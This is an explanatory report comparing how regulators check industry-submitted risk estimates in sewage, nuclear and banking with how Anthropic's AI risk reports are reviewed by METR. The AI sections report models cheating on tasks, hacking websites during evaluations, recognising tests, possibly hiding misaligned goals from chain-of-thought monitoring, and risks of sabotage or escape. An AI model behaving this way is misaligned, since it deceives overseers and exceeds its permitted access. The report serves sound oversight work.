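# How regulators test industry-submitted estimates of risk and harm

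## What firms report and why the figures need checking

Regulators in many industries base decisions on numbers that the regulated firms produced themselves. A sewage works tells the water authority how many pounds of a pollutant it released into the river, and a refinery reports its emissions to air. A nuclear operator estimates the yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor core, and a bank estimates how much it could lose in trading. Each of these numbers is a reported estimate, meaning a quantity that a regulated firm calculates or measures itself and gives to a regulator, who then uses it to grant a permit, charge a fee, set a capital requirement or leave a plant running. The European Union and California now also expect developers of the most capable AI models to submit assessments of the harm their models could cause.

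Firms produce these figures themselves mainly because they have the data, the equipment and the staff, although they usually gain from a low figure. The operator of a sewage works owns the flow meter, pays the laboratory and has people on site every day, while an inspector has many sites to cover and visits only occasionally. A reactor operator holds the drawings and maintenance records needed to work out how the plant might fail. Producing the figures can also be useful to the firm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear engineers use their accident calculations to find the critical points in a plant and put safety measures there.

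Outsiders depend even more on firms for information about AI. Anyone can sample a public river, but the developer of a commercial AI model holds its parameters, its training records and the logs of how employees use it, and some models are used only inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described an internal system called "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the system appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. Almost everything outsiders know about it therefore comes from Anthropic. Even METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had only the company's report as evidence when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section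 in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Regulators also need enough staff to check companies' figures. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for AI urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They assumed that the rules would cover between 5 and 15 companies. A unit that size could question the companies' analyses in some depth but could hardly redo them.

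### Three kinds of estimate

Some reported estimates come almost straight from an instrument and others almost entirely from a model. A measured load is close to the instrument. Load is the mass of a pollutant released into water over a period, and in American units the daily figure is

load (lb/day) = flow (million gallons/day) × concentration (mg/L) × 8.34

The constant 8.34 only converts units. A gallon of water weighs about 8.34 pounds, so a million gallons weigh about 8.34 million pounds. A litre of water weighs about a million milligrams, so 1 mg/L is about one part per million by weight, and a million gallons at that concentration carry about 8.34 pounds of pollutant. A works that discharges 10 million gallons a day at 5 mg/L has a load of 10 × 5 × 8.34 = 417 pounds a day. Even in this calculation, the operator often assumes that a few samples represent the concentration for the whole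 day, although a meter can record the flow continuously.

Where nobody measures the pollutant, the firm calculates it:

emission = activity × emission factor

An emission factor is an assumed amount of pollutant per unit of activity. If a factory burns 50 million cubic feet of gas a year and the factor is 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million cubic feet, the factory reports 5,000 pounds. If it has fitted a burner that cuts the pollutant by 60 percent, it multiplies by 0.4 and reports 2,000 pounds. The gas use is metered and the firm can show the bills, but no one has measured what leaves the chimney. The factor usually comes from tests on other equipment, and the 60 percent may too.

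A modelled probability is further still from any instrument. Nuclear operators use probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists accident sequences and adds up their probabilities. Each sequence begins with an event that upsets the plant and continues through the failure of the systems that should have contained it. The sum for the whole plant is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of reactor-core accidents per reactor per year:

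core damage frequency = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

where each f is the yearly frequency of one sequence. Take an invented plant that loses its outside power supply 0.04 times a year. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start 5 percent of the time, and in one case out of ten the staff do not restore power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, this sequence has a frequency of 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose that all other sequences add half as much again. The operator then reports 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about one accident in 67,000 years of operation.

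An inspector who doubts the 417 pounds can take a sample tomorrow, but no one can wait 67,000 years to check an estimated accident frequency. Four decades without an accident at a plant would be equally unsurprising if the true frequency were ten times higher. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the argument behind the number. The same is largely true of AI risk estimates, which have a weaker record to draw on.

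### What AI developers submit

In a risk report, an AI developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic writes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it made for itself, so it also decides whether to express the risk as a number. It has given its overall ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In a summary table from early 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low", but said it was higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low" and, as Axios reported, gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

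The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the misalignment part has a formal model behind it, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Misalignment here means, roughly, internal processing that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to stop, and splits each part of it into factors:

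risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm unmitigated

This is close to the reactor calculation, in which an initiating event meets a series of barriers that may fail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity and adds the condition "if you could measure these things". The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) express the factors in words. They describe unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

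Risks described in words cannot be multiplied together as numbers can. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 1 percent and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as an 80 percent chance that safeguards stop the harm, which leaves a 0.2 percent risk. Another might choose 5 percent and 60 percent, which leaves 2 percent. Both readings seem reasonable, yet they differ by a factor of ten. The final rating is also ambiguous. By Anthropic's own argument, as Zvi Mowshowitz relays it, the claims support "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz agrees with this cautious step, but a regulator could not tell from the two ratings whether the estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

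In the EU, Article 55(1) of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A code of practice sets out the detail, and the Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, and a company that declines must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

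Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, normally by the time they put a model on the market. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The report must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's text, these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples run from a single word such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore meet the rule on format with one word, although it must also use state-of-the-art methods and justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable.

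Other parts of the Model Report do contain numbers. Signatories must normally define measurable risk tiers, chiefly in terms of what a model can do. They must submit all evaluation results that bear on the risk, explain how they scored them, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation; the AI Office can ask for more. In a separate safety framework, they estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, for instance as a range of dates. The AI Office therefore receives a good deal of quantitative evidence about capabilities that it can re-examine, but signatories may still give the risk estimate itself, the step from capability to harm, only in words.

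California's duty comes from *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could argue over whether one chance in a thousand is "material".

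California law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Neither provision, as enacted in 2025, requires a probability or prescribes a format. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. These terms fit poorly with the law's preamble, in which the Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is quite similar but requires faster incident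 reporting and more detailed safety frameworks.

Firms have decent reasons for describing risk in words rather than numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates and combine the rates, but nobody can yet do the same with a neural network. Fine-tuning or a new release can change its behaviour, and there are few or no past cases of the worst harms to count. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise find no stable scientific consensus to build on. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that assessors should work with coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. Some researchers have attempted numerical models of narrower risks such as cyber misuse. Precise estimates aren't possible, but a regulator could still compare a band like "between 1 in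 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year" with a rival estimate.

Companies have also said little about how much risk they would accept, which weakens their incentive to estimate it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only published commitments, and internal practice may be better or worse.

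### Three sources of error

A reported estimate can be wrong because someone measured badly, chose a poor model or assumption, or lied. A regulator needs to know which of these to worry about, since a check that catches one may miss another.

Measurement error is the most familiar reason a reported figure can be wrong. If the sewage works' true flow is 10.5 million gallons a day and its true concentration is 6 mg/L, the load is about 525 pounds, a quarter more than the 417 it reported in good faith. More samples would average out the chance variation, and a calibrated second meter would reveal the bias. AI developers face the same problem when they test a model. They may fail to draw out its full ability, or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change its behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that evaluation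 awareness may be more common than the company believes. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because each would have the same bias. Counts of past incidents can also be wrong. thezvi recalls that Anthropic's models hacked real websites three times during evaluations in which they had unintended internet access, and that the company discovered this only in a large retrospective review.

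An estimate can be wrong even if every measurement is accurate, because the model or its assumptions may be wrong. In the invented reactor above, the two generators failed independently. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, and stops both at once. The chance that both fail rises from 0.25 percent to about 0.7 percent, and the core damage frequency for the whole plant rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Changing this one assumption more than doubles the estimated risk, even though the measured failure rates stay the same. An emission factor can mislead in a similar way if the factory's boiler is older than those used to calculate the average.

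In AI risk assessments, the choice of evidence can decide the result. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of "very low" risk from automated research rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Omissions also matter, because the total leaves out any accident sequence that nobody listed. Anthropic explicitly claims that its list is complete in the August report, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reader who rejects that claim has reason to doubt the total, however good the other evidence is.

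Deliberate misreporting is a different problem from honest error because the firm can make false data look tidy. A manager can invent a reading, or take the sample on a day when the plant runs clean. A reviewer who repeats the calculation from the firm's records will then get the firm's answer. To catch or deter this, a regulator needs evidence that the firm does not control, a witness, or a penalty large enough to make lying not worth the risk. The line between misreporting and honest error is unclear in practice. An analyst who always picks the lower of two defensible emission factors has told no lie, but the total still comes out low. California's law depends on this distinction, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A prosecutor could show that an operator reported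 417 pounds and knew of 800, but it is much harder to think of a fact that would prove a risk estimate of "low" false.

Regulators and researchers have developed several checks against these errors:

- Technical review, in which experts examine the firm's own data, assumptions and reasoning without a new model or measurement.
- Confirmatory models, which the regulator builds or runs itself to compare with the firm's result.
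- Independent measurement, at the source or from a distance.
- Tests of the product itself, whether a car or an AI model.
- Backtesting, the comparison of past predictions with what then happened.
- Third-party verifiers, private bodies that are neither firm nor regulator and check the firm's figures.
- Penalties for false reports, and unfavourable default values for firms that cannot support a better figure.

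## Reviewing the firm's own analysis

Regulators usually begin with technical review, because the firm has already assembled the material. Practice varies between industries, but a full review has roughly five steps. Regulators check that the submission is complete, question the firm, inspect the data and code, test the assumptions that most affect the result, and issue a finding.

In the invented example from the previous section, a reactor's operator reported a core damage frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Reviewers first check that they can follow the calculation, which requires the list of initiating events, the failure rates and their sources, and an account of how the operator treated fires, floods and earthquakes. Then they ask the operator why staff would fail to restore power in only one case out of ten, and whether that figure came from a timed drill or was chosen by an analyst. They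 also trace a sample of the inputs back to the original records, for instance the generators' 5 percent failure rate to a log of test starts, and rerun the calculation to see whether it gives the reported total.

In a sensitivity test, a reviewer changes an assumption within a plausible range and sees how much the total changes. As before, a shared cause behind one generator failure in ten raises the total to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the generators do fail independently but staff fail to restore power twice as often as the operator assumed, the total rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For a plant with both problems, it is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the factors multiply. Reviewers who changed only one assumption at a time and added the increases would get about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, missing almost a third of the risk.

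If the regulator would accept any risk below 10⁻⁴, all of these figures lead to the same decision, and the reviewers can leave the dispute about generators unresolved. If its limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵, they need better evidence before they can accept the estimate.

### Reactor risk assessments

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent more than two decades working out how much of a firm's risk analysis it has to check itself. A reactor operator that wants to change its licence, for instance to keep safety equipment out of service for longer during repairs, can support the request with its probabilistic risk assessment. NRC staff must then decide whether to trust the assessment, which covers the whole plant and which they could not re-examine in full for every request.

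The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use in 2004. Under the 2020 revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, engineers from the industry peer-review an operator's risk model against a published standard before the NRC sees the operator's request. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole model and concentrate on its key assumptions and any concerns the peer reviewers raised. Operators may use another approach if they can justify it.

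The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote the standard. It specifies what a risk assessment must contain but lets the analyst choose the method. Operators can meet many of the detailed requirements at different levels. To estimate the temperatures and pressures that safety equipment would face in an accident, for example, an operator could use generic calculations for a class of plants, realistic calculations from similar plants, or calculations specific to its own plant. The NRC expects the middle level, which represents current good practice, to be enough for most requests.

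The peer reviewers need experience of doing this kind of analysis themselves, and the NRC advises against letting them review work that they or their direct supervisors did or oversaw. They compare the model with the plant's design and procedures, judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and check the results against those for similar plants. Where the layout matters, as with fire or flooding, they also walk through the plant and may notice, for example, that a cable runs through a different room from the one shown on the drawing. The operator must fix the weaknesses the reviewers record or explain why these don't affect its request.

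NRC staff still have to check whether a sound model suits the decision at hand. The NRC gives the example of pipe failures. Operators don't normally model these, so peer reviewers can properly pass a model without them, but an operator that wants to change how it inspects its pipes needs a model that includes them. Staff may also check why an operator left out a hazard such as high winds. One acceptable reason is a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that the hazard would damage the core less than once in a million years. For new methods or unusual requests, staff can return to a deeper review.

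The NRC tested this division of labour at five plants in 2004 and 2005. *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program* (Tschiltz, 2005) describes how a team of staff and contractors spent a week at each site. The team graded the risk assessment against the standard before looking at the grades from the operator or the peer reviewers, so those grades could not influence its own. The two sets of grades mostly agreed, and Tschiltz concluded that peer review was an effective and efficient way to find weaknesses.

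But the peer reviewers had missed some things. A storm can cut the power to two neighbouring reactors at once, and both may then need equipment they share. At every site with more than one reactor, NRC staff found at least one such event missing from the model. At three sites they could not tell whether or how the operator had dealt with these events, although the earlier reviews had marked the requirement as met. Nearly every plant also had gaps in its documentation. The staff had a week, less time than the peer reviewers, and may have been too harsh in places. Tschiltz accepts that a closer look might have reversed some of their objections.

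This is good evidence that different engineers apply the standard in much the same way, but weaker evidence that the accident frequencies are right, because both teams worked largely from the same documents. A year later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC’s Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006) found that the agency was using risk assessments appropriately in the areas examined, but that some cases needed more technical review. Its formal findings concerned the plant models the NRC runs itself.

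Peer review can replace much of the regulator's work here because everyone has agreed in advance what a complete assessment contains. Such agreement takes time even in nuclear engineering. In March 2022, the NRC published a parallel guide for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water. The August 2026 revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, is still for trial use. AI developers and their reviewers have no comparable standard yet.

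### Bank models and patient records

The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed banks' risk models itself, on a much larger scale. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, which are their loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk. Large banks can calculate many of these weights with their own models, so a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank operate with less capital.

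Between 2016 and 2020 the ECB examined banks' own risk models in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. According to the ECB (2021), supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings that the banks had to remedy. In published answers, the ECB estimated that about a third of the findings had a material effect on capital requirements, governance or risk control.

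The review raised risk-weighted assets by €275 billion over three years, and Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) put the earlier undercount at 12 percent. The banks' main capital ratio, which divides their highest-quality capital by their risk-weighted assets, fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, according to *ECB’s models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* on the trade site Risk.net. The 12 percent probably refers only to the assets covered by the models under review, because a 12 percent rise in all of a bank's risk-weighted assets would have lowered a ratio of 14 percent by 1.5 points.

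In almost all its investigations of credit-risk models, the ECB found serious weaknesses in the estimates of loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower stops paying. Under the capital formula, a bank that estimates this share at 30 percent when the correct figure is 40 percent holds a quarter too little capital against the loan. The share is hard to estimate because a bank may spend years recovering money after a default and must decide how to treat cases where recovery is still under way.

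The number of findings is a poor measure of how wrong an estimate is. The ECB found 900 issues in 31 banks' models of market risk, the risk of losses in trading, and rated over a quarter of them as highly severe, according to *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*, also on Risk.net. Yet correcting them added only €11 billion to risk-weighted assets, or 4 percent of the total increase. To judge whether a review mattered, a regulator should ask for the estimates from before and after it.

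The ECB chose the topics it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between banks, so the €275 billion increase is an imperfect measure of how much banks' models understate risk in general. It also measures how far the models were from the rules as supervisors applied them, rather than from the losses banks later suffered. Still, purely random errors would have partly cancelled out, whereas a large net increase would be expected if banks tend to resolve doubtful questions in their own favour.

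Reviewers can also check the individual records behind a result, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that some researchers suspected of causing heart attacks. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had run a large trial, RECORD, that found no clear increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. In 2010 an FDA reviewer read a sample of the patient files and found cases that he thought had been mishandled, mostly in the drug's favour. At the agency's request, the company commissioned a team at Duke University to reassess the deaths, heart attacks and strokes from the records.

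The new estimates were close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. The re-examination provided good evidence against the charge that the trial had misclassified events. It could not fully rule out biased reporting, because doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking which drug. That knowledge may have affected what they reported, and a second reading of the files cannot recover unrecorded events.

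### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has tried to review AI risk reports in a similar way, but without a regulator's powers. It published reviews of Anthropic's work in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Anthropic decided what to share and which questions to answer, although it shared quite a lot.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received an unredacted draft of the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's tests for misalignment. METR also listed the assumptions behind its own judgement and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. This helps because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but that is harder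 when it has to answer a direct question.

Anthropic changed one of its answers after METR asked for details. It had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and Anthropic relied partly on reading the chain of thought. When Anthropic investigated further, it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the report.

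Anthropic described to METR how it had estimated the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, adjusted for better methods, but METR could not verify the figures directly. METR also sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistency.

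An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version has three significant and nine minor ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without putting them into words, and that it might recognise Anthropic's tests. It also could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, in part because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

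This argument was weaker by the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026, because the newer Opus 4.6 was more capable. METR again saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's two main objections were that Anthropic's tests for misalignment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, with no thorough study of how often the model recognized them as artificial, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

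METR's own testing increased its doubts. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a software task is very different from sabotage, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour that METR knew of, and METR suspected there was more.

The correspondence eased some of METR's concerns and raised another. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments and that people had then given those a basic check. This and other information led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment that measured how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This disclosure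 made METR slightly less worried about the model's high score, but METR also thought it somewhat more likely that other experiments had undetected faults.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It remained uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR also said its confidence rested partly on several weeks of uneventful public use.

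METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* looked more closely at the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's February rating for automated research. Anthropic had asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same result as 16 who thought it impossible, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR also thought the wording might nudge staff towards low answers, because the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

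The count was also wrong. Five of the 16 participants had first given a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR had accepted that all five changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person had been "clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a negative.

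Fifteen out of 16 is close to 16 out of 16, and METR did not suggest that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. But METR had examined the same survey a few weeks earlier and repeated the mistake because it relied on the company's summary. Even after the correction, METR had seen only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning from the survey to its conclusion. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI development dramatically, for instance by running all the experiments while people still set the direction, and that this might be enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had in mind.

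METR concludes in its summary that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field of research. A regulator would need to record its judgement of the risk rating separately from its judgement of the firm's evidence. If it recorded only that the reviewers agreed with the rating, Anthropic would have little reason to run a better survey, and the next report might rest on the same weak evidence when the model is more capable.

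METR published two versions of the March and May reviews, one on the report as first submitted and one on the corrected text it expected. It recommends reading the first. Without that version, a company could fix each mistake that reviewers found, and outsiders would not learn how many there had been.

These arrangements still depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews but did not. METR wants to limit this right in future to the removal of sensitive information. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to protect confidential details and removed nothing from the May review. Not every report gets a review with this kind of access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so, as thezvi points out.

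### False records and missing risks

Technical review works badly against a firm that falsifies its records consistently, because a false concentration in a sewage works' report will match the figure in its laboratory log. It helps somewhat if the reviewer also asks for the instrument's own files, the delivery note for the sample bottle and the technician's name. The firm must then forge more records, which often means that more people know about the fraud.

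METR interviewed employees on the same reasoning, since employees who have not seen the official answers would have trouble repeating a false one. But a single interview offers little protection. In a comment on its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's might be harder to mislead.

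Omissions are also difficult because the reviewer has nothing to inspect. The NRC partly addresses this by publishing a list of hazards that every risk assessment should cover, so that a reviewer can notice if one, such as external flooding, is missing. But models that had passed peer review still omitted the events affecting neighbouring reactors, which were already in the standard. Reviewers of AI risk assessments have no agreed list to start from. METR could point out that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation only because METR had thought about the danger independently.

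Even a well-chosen question won't uncover a problem the firm doesn't know about. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that the disclosure worsened its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have opened well before the February report. METR did not review the February sections on such weapons, but if it had asked whether the filters were working, Anthropic would probably have sincerely said yes. To find the gap, someone would have had to send the filters a dangerous request and check whether they blocked it.

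## Building a second model to compare

Reviewers who work through a firm's analysis tend to see the same risks the firm saw, so some regulators build a confirmatory model of their own to get a second opinion. They usually take the description of the plant or loan book from the firm, because nobody else has it, but use their own failure rates, methods and judgements where they can.

The invented reactor from the earlier sections shows how this works. Its operator put the frequency of core damage after a loss of outside power at 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and reported 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole plant. Suppose the regulator accepts the operator's drawings and its figures for all other sequences, but models the loss of power from industry-wide records. It gets about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for this sequence and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the plant. To find out why, its analysts put their own inputs into the operator's model one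 at a time:

| Input | Operator | Regulator | Effect on the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of outside power per year | 0.04 | 0.03 | × 0.75 |
| Chance that both generators fail | 0.25% | 0.53% | × 2.1 |
| Chance that staff don't restore power in time | 10% | 20% | × 2 |

The three effects multiply to about 3.2, which accounts for the whole gap. The generator figures differ mainly because the regulator allows for failures with a shared cause. The two sides can now argue about generators and staff and look for evidence.

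Comparing only the totals would have been misleading. If the regulator had copied the operator's 10 percent for staff, its total would have been 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, close enough to the operator's 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to look like agreement. But the models' figures for the generators would still have differed by a factor of two, and the regulator's lower rate of power losses would have hidden part of that difference in the totals. If the true figure for staff were 30 percent, both totals would have been too low for the same reason, and comparing the models could not have revealed the error.

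### The NRC's plant models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own risk model of every operating power reactor in the United States. According to its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, 75 models covered 99 reactors in 2015. The models grew out of two sets of simplified accident diagrams from the early 1980s. NRC staff use them mainly to judge how serious an incident or a safety violation was. An operator that wants to change its licence still relies on its own peer-reviewed model.

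The NRC builds all its models to a common pattern, so an analyst can move from one plant to another without relearning the conventions. It supplies standard values for how often accidents begin, equipment fails and staff make mistakes, based largely on its own studies of operating experience across the industry. Its models are usually less detailed than the operators', but they are more sophisticated in some areas, including failures with a shared cause and the recovery of electrical power.

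In 2005 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff compared their models with plant operators' models during site visits. About 80 percent of the NRC's core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators', according to the agency's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013). Staff could explain most of the differences. The NRC had typically used an industry average where the operator used its own plant's record, and in some cases a few modelling assumptions caused a large gap.

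An operator with unusually reliable pumps has a good reason to use its own record. But a plant may also have had few failures by luck, and an average over many plants is less sensitive to luck. A regulator that finds two models differ because one uses the plant's record and the other uses the average still has to decide which figure is better for that plant.

The comparison covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, such as a burst pipe or a failed pump. By 2015, only 22 of the 75 models included fires and external hazards such as earthquakes. For the plants covered by the other 53, the NRC had no second model of these dangers to compare with the operator's.

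In 2006, the NRC's inspector general recommended a formal process for keeping the models consistent with the plants, and the NRC then wrote its quality assurance plan. Under the plan, developers must record significant differences between a model and the plant, track errors until they are resolved, and test how much the result depends on major differences from the operator's assumptions. Analysts must use the current official version of a model, not a colleague's modified copy. When a violation looks serious, the NRC also asks the operator for its view, which gives the operator a chance to correct mistakes about its plant.

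The NRC holds its own models to a lower technical standard than operators' models. It aims for the lowest level of the industry standard and accepts that its models won't always meet it. Outside reviewers who examined two of the models around 2009 found them suitable for checking an operator's assessment and prompting questions about it, given the limited data and resources of the laboratory that builds them. A simple model can do this well, as long as nobody treats its answer as the correct one.

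The NRC's models can fall out of date because operators alter their plants more often than the agency makes significant updates. The NRC aimed to significantly update 10 to 12 models a year, but a lack of resources limited it to six in 2015. Each model would be updated roughly every seven years at the target rate and every twelve at the 2015 rate, though staff also made smaller changes to about 30 models that year.

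The NRC's models are also less independent of the operators' models than they look. A risk model needs success criteria, which specify how many pumps or valves are enough to cool the core and how long the staff have to act. The NRC takes these criteria largely from the operators' models (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018, *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*). Some of its fire models also come from the operators' models, including the one for the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

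If an operator wrongly believes that two valves are enough to relieve the pressure, the mistake can carry over into the NRC's model, and the two results will agree. Simulating the physics of the accident gives better evidence about a shared input than any number of matching totals, so NRC researchers do this themselves for selected criteria like this one. Dennis and colleagues planned such calculations for one common type of reactor after noticing that plants that should behave alike had different criteria. Earlier calculations had confirmed some criteria and led the NRC to revise others.

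The industry has sometimes asked why the NRC needs its own models. In 2016 NRC staff considered keeping the models, buying access to the operators' models, or using only the operators' results. The NRC dropped the last option because relying on a firm's results without independently verifying them conflicts with its role as a regulator, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017).

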